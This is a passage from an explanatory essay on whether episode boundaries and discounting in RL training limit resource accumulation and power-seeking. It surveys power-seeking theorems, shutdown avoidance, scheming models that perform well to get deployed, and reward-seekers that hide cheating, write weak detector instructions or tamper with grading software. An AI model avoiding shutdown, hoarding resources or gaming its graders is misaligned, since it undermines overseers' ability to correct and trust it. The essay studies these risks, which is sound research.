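*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, makes a related distinction between an episode and a session, which is one continuous period of interaction. An episode can span several sessions if the system's state persists, so it may not end when a conversation does.

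Memory can also disappear during an episode. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for graphics chips over several attempts, with test results after each one. The model's full reasoning would have exceeded the amount of text it could handle, so they deleted the reasoning from earlier attempts and kept the programs, the results and a summary by the model. If the model prepares for a later attempt but the summary omits the purpose, that preparation might be of little use two attempts later.

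### What changes when a life has no end

The average reward per step, the usual measure for tasks without an end, favours accumulation much more strongly than a long episode does. If the tool lasts forever, acquiring it raises the long-run average from 1 to 1.5, whether the agent gives up 20 or 20 million units of reward for it, because a one-time loss averages to zero over infinitely many steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 should give up at most 49.5 units for the same tool.

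The result depends on the tool lasting. If it broke every 30 steps and the agent spent 20 on a replacement each time, the average would fall from 1 to about 0.82. An endless life rewards accumulation only to the extent that what the agent accumulates lasts or takes little to maintain.

Discounting can also make an agent choose the worse of two routines. In an example that Schneckenreither adapts from earlier work, a robot can repeatedly run a printer errand, which averages 1 reward per step, or a longer mail errand, which averages 2. When γ is below about 0.80, the robot chooses the printer errand because the reward for the mail errand comes later. Developers who want good long-run performance therefore usually set γ close to 1. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) recommends replacing discounting in continuing tasks, with average reward as one alternative.

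### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A tool that adds a fixed amount to reward is an unusually simple resource. Money, by contrast, is useful largely because it keeps many options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea. Rohin Shah, a coauthor, later raised the objection from episode boundaries.

They use a *Markov decision process*, a model made up of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Here the number of states is finite, and the agent always knows which one it is in. For a given reward function, an *optimal policy* earns the highest possible return. Their question is which actions would be optimal for most reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

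POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state and V(s, γ) is the best discounted return available from it. The average is over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer control. The factor in front turns the total into something like a reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

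Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state receives that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3.

Now suppose the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but has to come straight back after each visit. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because for a short-sighted agent one visit is as good as moving there. When γ is near 1, POWER drops to about 0.58, because the agent cannot stay in the neighbouring state even if that state is better.

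Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Consider a fork where the left path leads to one permanent outcome and the right path leads to a choice between two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is on the right. More generally, they show that if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many shufflings favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer.

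The scope of this result depends on the discount factor, γ. One version holds for every γ, but it requires the two sets of options to match closely, including in their timing, and few environments meet that requirement. Turner and colleagues prove a second version for average reward. It covers more environments because it compares only where the agent can end up in the long run. This version implies that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and there are usually many others to settle in. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

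"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 therefore still does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves to future work how often such an action is also optimal at those discount factors. It explicitly conjectures that when γ is near 1, optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

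This argument assumes a life that never ends, and its implications for bounded episodes are less clear. If every path led to the same blank end state after 30 steps, every policy would have the same long-run average reward, and the average-reward theorem would give no basis for preferring one over another. But in the paper's Pac-Man example, the "game over" state preserves the final position of everything on the board, so there are many possible endings. A coding task scored by tests on the finished files also has many possible endings. Resources that keep more endings within reach can be useful during such a task, though this gives the agent no reason to want them afterwards.

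Other work also suggests that the basic idea doesn't require endless life. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the endless process with a finite tree of choices in which only the final outcomes matter, so there is no discounting. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power helps with most goals, but one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

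Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model also runs for a finite number of steps without discounting, and it models resources explicitly. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts into some region of the world, and sometimes more. If an agent doesn't care what happens in that region and can use the extra resources to do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

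### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power may be useful for many goals, but argues that this doesn't mean agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Arguments for catastrophe need the further claim that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

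In his earlier paper on the theorems, Thorstad points out that POWER measures how well an agent can achieve what it values, which may have nothing to do with control over anyone else. An agent that valued being shut down above everything could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down. He also objects that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for inferring that an agent that keeps its options open will accumulate resources. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

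His most vivid objection to the shuffling uses the example of someone who meets an old lady and could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts favor a different act over helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to do anything but help.

He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. A sophisticated agent might notice that the dreams are much alike and not care how many there are. In that case, counting states is also a poor guide to how it will respond to shutdown. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to prevent it from causing harm.

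The objection to shuffling seems right for predictions about real systems, since developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to avoid rewarding power. But much of Thorstad's criticism concerns catastrophe, and a system could be acquisitive without wanting to disempower anyone. The tool example doesn't rely on shuffling, because its reward function is known and we can calculate whether the tool is worth buying.

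The inference from people to AI has a more basic limit. The theorem describes optimal policies, which are defined by the return they earn and need not contain a desire for anything. As with the coins, the same purchases could come from calculation, habit or a liking for tools.

Later theorems apply somewhat better to trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a range of decision-makers, including some that are far from optimal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Because they assume a learned goal, their result leaves open whether an agent comes to want what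 was useful in training for its own sake.

### Do developers discount when they train language models?

Discounting is common in games and robotics. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) gives 0.99 as a typical γ for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. For language models, however, nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and researchers rarely try other values, according to a survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

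One reason is that a model's response always ends, so the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting. Another is that a "step" is often a single *token*, a word or part of a word, and the only reward usually comes at the end. With γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would have about 0.004% of its full value. With γ = 1, the return at every token is the final reward.

Undiscounted reward is also common for agents that act over many turns. Both *StraTA* (2026) and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) use it for the whole trajectory. GRPO, a popular training method, compares the final scores of several attempts at the same task. In its basic form, it gives every action in a better-than-average attempt the same credit, no matter how early the action came.

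A pass-or-fail reward also changes what an agent gives up to prepare. Getting the tool in the example reduces the agent's reward, whereas preparing for a coding task may only use up turns. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and could raise this to 70% by working on a testing program for ten turns. Without discounting, training favours the extra work as long as there are enough turns left. With γ = 0.95 per turn, success ten turns later is worth only about 60% as much, so preparing has an expected return of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for starting the task immediately.

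But the reward for success is fixed, so an agent that is already certain to pass gains nothing from more computing time or passwords. Taking them doesn't lower its score either, unless doing so interferes with the task or uses up too many turns. Training on such a reward therefore favours having enough resources to pass, but not accumulating them without limit.

Some evidence suggests that undiscounted training sacrifices individual steps for the final result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) followed a model through training on multi-turn coding tasks. The reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average reward for single steps, which was measured but not used in training, fell by 0.097. The model may have given up reward on single steps to succeed later, or it may have neglected steps that the final score doesn't check.

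Some developers do discount later rewards. Baronio and colleagues used γ = 0.4 per attempt when training Kevin, which gives an effective horizon of less than two attempts. Each program's reward was its own score plus the discounted scores of later programs. If a failed program was followed by a correct one that scored 1.3, the failed program therefore received 0.52 from that score. They found that γ = 0.4 worked better over eight attempts than γ = 0.8. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a discounted return for each step.

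Others use discounting to make models work faster. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. A smaller γ led it to use fewer turns, close to the number needed by the best strategy, which halves the range each time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers γ as far as possible without losing accuracy, to shorten the model's reasoning.

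Later success can count in full even when the software sets γ below 1. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), some developers use such a value in an intermediate calculation to reduce random variation, but leave the final reward undiscounted. Training can also penalise delay when γ is 1. Yang and colleagues describe methods that reduce the reward for overlong responses or give them none, which would also discourage slow preparation.

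These are published methods, and the companies with the strongest models disclose few such details about their own training. But when γ is 1, as it usually is in the published work, future rewards are not discounted, so only the half of the objection about episode boundaries applies.

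## Can training reward effects that fall in a later episode?

The objection from episode boundaries assumes that training cannot credit an action with anything that happens after the episode ends. If some coins in the coin game carried over after the reset, an agent that finished one game with many coins would start the next with an advantage. Whether training reinforced saving coins would depend on how the algorithm assigns credit.

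### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode from the *intuitive episode*. The incentivized episode is the period within which consequences affect the weight updates. The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers find natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, its incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update could respond to anything that happened after the run ended.

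The two often match, since developers tend to pick a unit that ends with a reward and a reset, but calling something an episode doesn't make them match. Carlsmith gives the example of language models, which first learn by predicting text one token at a time. In the standard architecture, computation done at one token is still available when the model predicts later ones, so training also rewards the model for preparing for them. The model can therefore learn to look ahead even if someone calls each prediction an episode.

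*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not be a single transcript. If a model completes a task and then earns a separate reward for reviewing its own work, the task and the review are two episodes. If several copies of a model work on one project and receive one score, their transcripts all belong to the same episode. One copy could then be rewarded for securing computing time that another copy uses to raise the shared score.

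Some researchers deliberately credit actions in one labelled episode with rewards from later ones. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task. Each attempt started from the same position, but the model could read its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them. An action's return included the rewards from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times those from the next attempt and 0.36 times those from the one after. Actions that revealed something useful in a failed first game of Minesweeper could therefore be credited with 0.36 times the reward for winning the third. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, this method raised success rates by 14 percentage points on Minesweeper, 11 on a box-pushing puzzle and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

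*MAGE* (2026) trains an agent over a series of games against the same opponent, using the reward from the final game, so an early loss doesn't reduce the agent's reward if the agent learns from it. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also resets the environment between attempts but lets the agent see the full transcript. In these experiments, training does reward the agent for gathering information about the task in one episode and using it in another. None of them tests whether the agent would save something like money for a later episode.

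### Is the concept confused?

The only commenter on Carlsmith's post on this subject argues that the incentivized episode is a confused idea. Carlsmith describes it as a unit of time for which, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about anything later. The commenter replies that this definition only rules out pressure from later consequences, and that earlier ones could still push the model towards caring about what comes later.

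If developers had excellent tools for reading a network's internal workings, they could reward any pattern that indicated concern for next year. Each update would respond to something that had already happened, but training would still be pushing for a long-term goal about as directly as it could. The commenter therefore prefers to call the unit the "incentivizing episode".

Ordinary reward can have a similar effect without any such tools. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum essay on how AI systems might come to care about later episodes, describes a hypothetical agent that adds features to a company's software. A programmer scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. An agent that learns to forecast user growth and aim for it will get high scores before any new users arrive. Similarly, an evaluator who approves of an agent buying extra servers because they should be useful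 next year rewards accumulation now, even if no later benefit ever affects the training updates.

Carlsmith anticipates part of this. He accepts that developers who reward a model for appearing to promote long-term profit may get a model that really pursues it, and that it would be natural to call this direct pressure. He still classes the goal as a *beyond-episode goal* because the profits themselves never affect the updates. The commenter allows that the correction might only change something from impossible by definition to rare.

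The objection seems right, but the concept of the incentivized episode is still useful because it identifies which of an agent's gains can bring it reinforcement. It doesn't limit what the agent may come to want, and anyone who uses it as such a limit is assuming the point in dispute.

### The cooperation test of 2020

Carlsmith uses an example to show how a labelled episode boundary can mislead. Once a day, an agent chooses between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Over a hundred days, an agent that always takes the 1 earns 100, while one that always gives earns 990, because it receives 10 every day after the first. If developers call each day an episode, it isn't obvious which of the two agents training will produce.

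Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already run such a test with smaller payoffs. They called giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting", after the prisoner's dilemma, and used these rewards:

| | Defects today | Cooperates today |
|---|---|---|
| Defected yesterday | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated yesterday | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises today's reward by ½ and lowers tomorrow's by 1. A constant defector therefore averages −½ per day and a constant cooperator 0. The agent couldn't see what it had done the day before, and the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so in principle only the current day's reward should count.

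Their basic learner used REINFORCE, a simple *policy-gradient* method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. It learned to defect, because defecting adds ½ to today's reward. Yesterday's cooperation adds 1, but it does so whichever action the agent takes today. Since the agent chooses without knowing what it did yesterday, this extra 1 strengthens both actions and, averaged over many updates, favours neither. An agent that cooperated yesterday does better today, which could seem to reinforce its whole pattern of behaviour, and Carlsmith himself was unsure whether it would.

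The *Q-learning* agent kept a running average of the reward for each action and chose the action with the higher average, apart from a 10% chance of exploring. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, typically on 80 to 90% of steps, and it was still doing so in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the researchers set up the start by hand, giving the agent an invented record of a defection that had earned −½ and beginning the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

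The cooperation came from a correlation between one day's action and the next. The agent's average reward for each action never measured the benefit of cooperating for the next day. An agent in the habit of cooperating has usually cooperated the day before, so cooperating mostly earns it 0. If it switches to defecting, the first defection earns ½ but the following ones earn −½, so the average for defecting soon falls again. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07, which means that about 43% of defections came straight after cooperation and about 7% of cooperative steps came straight after a defection. Because the agent has to switch back as often as it switches away, it must have been cooperating about 86% of the time, which fits what the researchers observed.

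*Population-based training* adds another layer of selection. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, the software overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and judged each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still had γ = 0.

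In an example adapted from the paper, five learners all cooperate and score 0. One starts to defect and scores ½, so the software replaces another learner with a copy of it, and the copy also scores ½ once. After that, both score −½ because of their own earlier defections, and copies of the cooperators gradually replace them. The selection step compares learners in the situations that their own past behaviour has created, whereas REINFORCE compares actions within a situation.

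The researchers suspected that the longer timescale and the correlation between successive actions both contributed to cooperation. To test the timescale separately, they replaced the population with an outer learner that maximised total reward over the interval. This learner produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. The Q-learning runs, which had no outer loop, suggest that the correlation alone can also be enough.

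They also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the game so that one learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner comes next. This cut cooperation almost to the level of the basic learner in most cases, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also produced larger changes in who used the service and what interested them.

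No direct replication seems to have appeared since 2020. The closest later work is theoretical. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) studies Q-learning and similar methods in settings where rewards depend on the agent's own policy. In it, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a learner which explores thoroughly, and increasingly picks the action it rates highest, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one where every action the agent takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy. In the 2020 game only constant defection is ratifiable, because defecting earns ½ more however often the agent cooperates.

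The cooperative Q-learners don't contradict the theorem, because they kept exploring at a fixed rate and never settled on a policy. Bell and colleagues also found that the frequencies of a learner's actions can stabilize even if its policy doesn't, which may be what happened in those runs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still relies on the theorem as the standard result for such settings.

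For language models, the REINFORCE result matters most because common methods such as PPO and GRPO also use policy gradients. GRPO normally compares attempts that share a starting point, so a good starting position gives none of them an advantage. Such training probably won't reward an agent for leaving something useful to later episodes. But the 2020 learners were tiny and the game was built to expose the effect, so the experiment gives little idea of how strong the other incentives might be in a large model.

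### Selection outside the weight updates

Population-based training is an example of an *outer loop*, a process that selects among systems while an inner process trains each of them. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical group of 100 stamp-collecting agents, each rewarded for the stamps it collects that day. Every 50 days, the software copies the best 50 over the worst 50. The daily rewards give an agent no reason to prepare for tomorrow, but the copying favours agents that prepared anyway.

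Weight updates that count only the reward from one 30-step episode discourage buying the 20-point tool, even if the tool survives into later episodes. But if it does survive, an agent that buys it at the start finishes ten such episodes 129.5 points ahead of one that never does. Developers who run several agents for ten episodes and keep the one with the highest total would therefore favor agents that buy the tool.

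An outer loop can reward saving in this way only if something from an early episode raises a later score and the selection compares agents that saved with agents that didn't. Choosing among *checkpoints*, the copies of a model's weights that developers store during training, often fails the first condition. If every test starts in a clean environment, nothing gathered during training can raise a checkpoint's score, so the choice rewards skill but not savings. If files from training remained on the test server, the choice could reward both.

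Developers also look at how a model turned out, change their methods, and train another. Carlsmith calls this "grad student descent" and thinks it is weak enough, compared with the weight updates, to ignore when estimating the risk of scheming. *Non-myopia stories* treats its strength as an open question. Choosing the best of 16 models supplies at most four bits of information, very little compared with many thousands of weight updates. But a single bit is enough to decide between two models that the weight updates favor equally, such as one that pursues coins until move twenty and one that pursues them indefinitely.

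One model's outputs can also become training data for the next. If developers keep the transcripts that scored well, the new model learns whatever those transcripts contain, including habits that had nothing to do with the score. A model that stockpiled files during successful tasks could pass on that habit, even if the files never helped. Carlsmith cites a related suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that tendencies good at propagating themselves would become more common over successive rounds of training. Carlsmith considers such effects generally weak too, though they would presumably grow as developers relied more on earlier models' outputs and checked them less.

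### How a motivation gains influence

The *behavioral selection model*, which Redwood Research uses to compare possible AI motivations, shows weight updates and outer loops in one causal diagram. A motivation here is any pattern in the network that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result. To apply the model, one works out what a motivation would lead the system to do, then follows the diagram's arrows to see whether those actions would give the motivation more influence over the system's later behaviour.

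If a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests its program passes, a motivation to check the program for errors leads to more passed tests and hence more reward. The weight update then strengthens whatever in the network favoured the checking. Developers' decisions also affect how much influence a motivation has. If they discard a model after a bad evaluation, its motivations lose all influence, however much reward they led to in training.

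A desire for resources can appear at different points in this diagram. If a model secures computing time that helps it during a task, the reward comes afterward, so weight updates can strengthen the drive to secure it.

By contrast, power that a system gains long after training comes after selection has ended. A system that already wanted such power would have a reason to perform well in training, because developers would then be more likely to deploy it. Good performance would preserve the desire, even though training never rewarded having power. Resets don't prevent this. But the system must already have a long-term goal, and whether short episodes could produce one is a separate question.

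Selection on behaviour can't fully determine which motivation a system develops. Redwood Research points out that a desire for reward, a long-term goal and a jumble of narrow habits could all produce nearly the same high-scoring behaviour in training. Which one develops also depends on other factors, such as which is simplest for the network to learn. If developers repeatedly discard models that visibly pursue reward, they may inadvertently favour models motivated to stay in use.

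### Reward in one episode or in many

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong distinguishes systems that want reward for its own sake by how far ahead they look. An *on-episode reward-seeker* wants a high score on its current task, much like the system that Shah expects by default. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* wants reward for some larger self, such as every copy of the model. This larger self might seem natural to a language model early in training, because the text it has learned from usually refers to an AI by name, as if it were one individual.

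If episodes affect one another, training tends to penalise the desire for reward beyond the current episode. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting what it did. A model that seeks reward beyond the episode might keep quiet so that future copies could go on cheating, and it would score worse as a result. Copies working on shared code face a similar conflict if each earns reward for its own part, since a copy that stops to help another loses time on its own work. A model might also tamper with the software that will grade later episodes, but even successful tampering uses up actions in the current episode and may bring a penalty if a monitor notices.

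In all these cases the model gives up reward now for reward later, as the cooperators did in the 2020 game, and policy-gradient training discourages this for the same reason. But if cooperating had not reduced that day's reward, REINFORCE with γ = 0 would not have favoured either action.

Isolated episodes closely resemble the version with no sacrifice, because a model that can't affect other episodes has no occasion to give anything up for them. The narrow and broad desires therefore lead to almost the same behaviour and earn almost the same reward. The main disadvantage of the broader desire is that the model might waste time thinking about other episodes. Thorough resets thus prevent training from rewarding concern for later episodes, but they also remove most of the occasions on which training would penalise it. According to the analysis, current training mostly lacks such penalties,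 but they will probably become more common as developers train models to work together.

For near-future models, the analysis gives a 55% chance to on-episode reward-seeking and 45% to beyond-episode reward-seeking. The 45% consists of 20% for models that simply have the broader desire and 25% for models that also adapt their behaviour during training to keep it. The case for the on-episode kind rests partly on an expectation of some interaction between episodes, and partly on doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals from training. The analysis also describes a model's sense of self as easy to change. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with that one conversation.

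These percentages assume that a model is one of these kinds of reward-seeker, so they don't estimate how likely a model is to want reward at all. They are also tentative judgements with little experimental support. The main example of a broader desire is a transcript from a model that researchers had deliberately made prone to cheating. When someone asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it wrote weak ones, even though the detector would never be used on that episode.

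A model that wanted reward in later episodes, even if it didn't want money or power, would have a use for anything that survived a reset, such as a password or access to the grading software. A model that wanted reward only in the current episode would have no reason to keep either once its task was over.

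## What happens in experiments that change the horizon or remove resets?

A direct test of the objection from episode boundaries would train two groups of agents in the same world, cut off the return at a boundary for only one group, and compare how much the agents accumulate. The closest published experiments do the first two but measure how well the agents perform, so they provide only indirect evidence about accumulation.

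### When a fall no longer ends the episode

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained five kinds of simulated robot to move forward as fast as possible. Whenever a robot fell or flipped over, the simulator put it back in its starting position and subtracted 10 points. In the episodic version, the return stopped at the fall, while in the continuing version it also included rewards earned after the reset. The resets were the same in both versions, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of ending the return at a fall.

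The researchers trained four standard algorithms on each robot, with ten runs of three million steps each. They then ran all the trained policies for 10,000 steps under the continuing rules. Training under the continuing rules led to more reward per step in 16 of the 20 pairings of robot and algorithm, and to more falls in 13, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Three robots that fall easily (a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper) fell more often after this training in 11 of their 12 pairings. The half-cheetah robot fell less often with all four algorithms. The trend was broadly similar in six Atari games.

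The effect is clearest in the humanoid trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages varied actions as well as high reward. After episodic training, it fell about once in 10,000 steps and earned 6.16 points per step. After training in the continuing setting, it fell 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.01 points per step.

Wan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the penalty for falling was small compared with the extra reward from moving aggressively. At 10 points each, 164 falls reduced the reward by only about 0.16 points per step, while the humanoid earned 1.85 more per step. Under episodic training, a fall loses far more reward because it also cuts off all later reward. For a robot earning 6 points per step with γ = 0.99, that later reward is worth about 600 points, so the robot does better by staying upright, even if it has to move more slowly.

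However, the frequent falls weren't necessary for high reward. When the researchers raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the robots fell less often in 15 of the 20 pairings. The soft actor-critic humanoid fell about 2 times instead of 215, and its reward before penalties hardly changed (7.61 per step instead of 7.64).

In this experiment, the episode boundary made agents more protective of their current position. In the coin game, the boundary instead makes saving pointless, but that game always ends after twenty moves, whereas a robot can delay its boundary by staying on its feet. A language-model agent whose task ends when its computing budget runs out might also learn to protect that budget. The robots had nothing to save, so the experiment is better evidence about caution than about hoarding.

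*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) reports an extreme case of the same effect. The study's hopper earned 1 point for every step on which it didn't fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. In the continuing version, falling at first carried no penalty. The hopper learned to dive forward, fall over and let the simulator stand it up again, because diving was faster than hopping. This gave it more reward per step in most runs than episodic training did, but it earned less between resets than it could have by standing still for 1,000 steps. After the researchers removed the 1-point reward for staying upright and subtracted 500 points for each fall, continuing training worked as well as episodic training.

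The hopper was exploiting the reset, which carried no penalty. An agent whose objective includes later rewards has no general reason to avoid resets, and it may seek them out if it loses little reward and ends up in a better position.

### What happens without resets

Removing resets usually makes learning harder. Wan and colleagues also trained simulated robots without any resets and compared them with robots that were returned to a starting position at random, on average once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Overall, the robots with random resets did much better. Without resets, a humanoid meant to stand up spent long periods stuck in a low position. A swimming robot kept turning in the same direction, so its angle reading drifted to values the robot had never encountered. When the researchers made the reading start again after each full turn, three of the four algorithms improved several-fold.

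Farrahi and Mahmood had similar trouble with a simulated arm that earned 100 points for each target it reached. With a reset every 50 steps, it learned the task. Without these resets, it failed or learned much more slowly in most runs, often staying still or getting stuck at the limit of a joint. The researchers attribute this to the agent valuing a few positions too highly and repeatedly returning to them. In simulation, they could fix the problem either by adjusting the network that estimates values or by making the agent act more randomly whenever its reward stopped improving. They tried each fix once on a real robot arm, and only the second worked.

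*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared agents trained with resets to agents trained in one long life, all in small grid worlds. One task was to find lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. Agents that were reset after each salad, or after 200 steps, later solved 12% of the test tasks. Agents without resets solved none, and often got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients. When the training world changed more on its own, agents without resets solved 70% and agents with resets solved 95%.

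An uninterrupted life did not by itself lead any of these agents to accumulate resources patiently. But an agent in the salad task could carry only one object at a time, so it had little opportunity to stockpile. The agents also failed mainly because they did not explore. A modern language model already knows a great deal when its training on tasks begins, so it may be much less likely to fail in this way.

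### Resets that the training software ignores

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) studies resets and discounting separately. In one task, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the drop. Sending the agent back to the start at random moments sped up its learning but left its final route the same. Lowering the discount factor γ changed the best route. The goal is far away and the cliff is near, so an agent with a low γ gives more weight to the danger and takes a longer path away from the edge.

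The resets did not change the agent's route because the software did not update the agent's value estimates when it moved the agent back. The estimates therefore continued to describe an uninterrupted life. Farrahi and Mahmood handled timed resets the same way.

This detail matters for accumulation. If a reset removes the 20-point tool every 30 steps, the tool returns less than the 20 points spent on it. An agent will still learn to buy it if the agent bootstraps with γ = 0.99, cannot see when the next reset is due, and makes no update when the reset comes. It will estimate the tool's benefit at 49.5, as if the tool lasted forever.

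Resets alone don't guarantee that an agent learns to stop saving. The training method also has to account for the savings disappearing. Methods that score a language model's whole attempt by its final result avoid this error because they count only the reward the attempt received.

### Longer horizons and a game with gold

An agent may not learn from distant rewards even with γ closer to 1. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, most of their agents did worse. The humanoid's advantage over random movement shrank by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm.

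The difficulty is partly numerical. For a robot that earns about 6 points per step, the expected future reward is about 600 with γ = 0.99 and about 6,000 with γ = 0.999. Most of this total is the same in every situation, and the network has to detect the small differences between situations on top of it. Farrahi and Mahmood's continuing algorithm subtracts the average reward from every reward, which removes much of the shared part. Its performance depended less on γ than the episodic version's did, especially when γ was close to 1.

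OpenAI managed to train its system, OpenAI Five, with a much longer horizon in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Heroes collect gold to buy items that make them stronger, so gold gathered early can help win a fight much later. OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI (2018) described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, so that a reward lost half its weight after five minutes instead of 46 seconds. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, reported a higher value, about 0.99984, for the system that beat the world champions in 2019. Its effective horizon was 14 minutes, compared with about one minute at the start of training.

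In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues tested the horizon more directly. They took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon (γ = 0.9993) and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. This is good evidence that training can reinforce actions whose benefits arrive thousands of steps later.

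The agents' style of play also changed over the ten months of training. Early on, they preferred large group fights to building up resources for later, and had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later, they avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing, and concentrated resources on their strongest heroes. This looks like the effect of a longer horizon, but the horizon may not be the cause, because OpenAI also enlarged the network and changed many other settings during those months, and the agents became more skilled. Even the final system used its resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes.

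A longer horizon could also make gold less important. OpenAI noted that taking control of the map often means giving up gold, because the team has to gather for an attack. Raiman and colleagues likewise say the high γ shifts weight towards destroying towers and winning, and away from short-term gains such as collecting gold.

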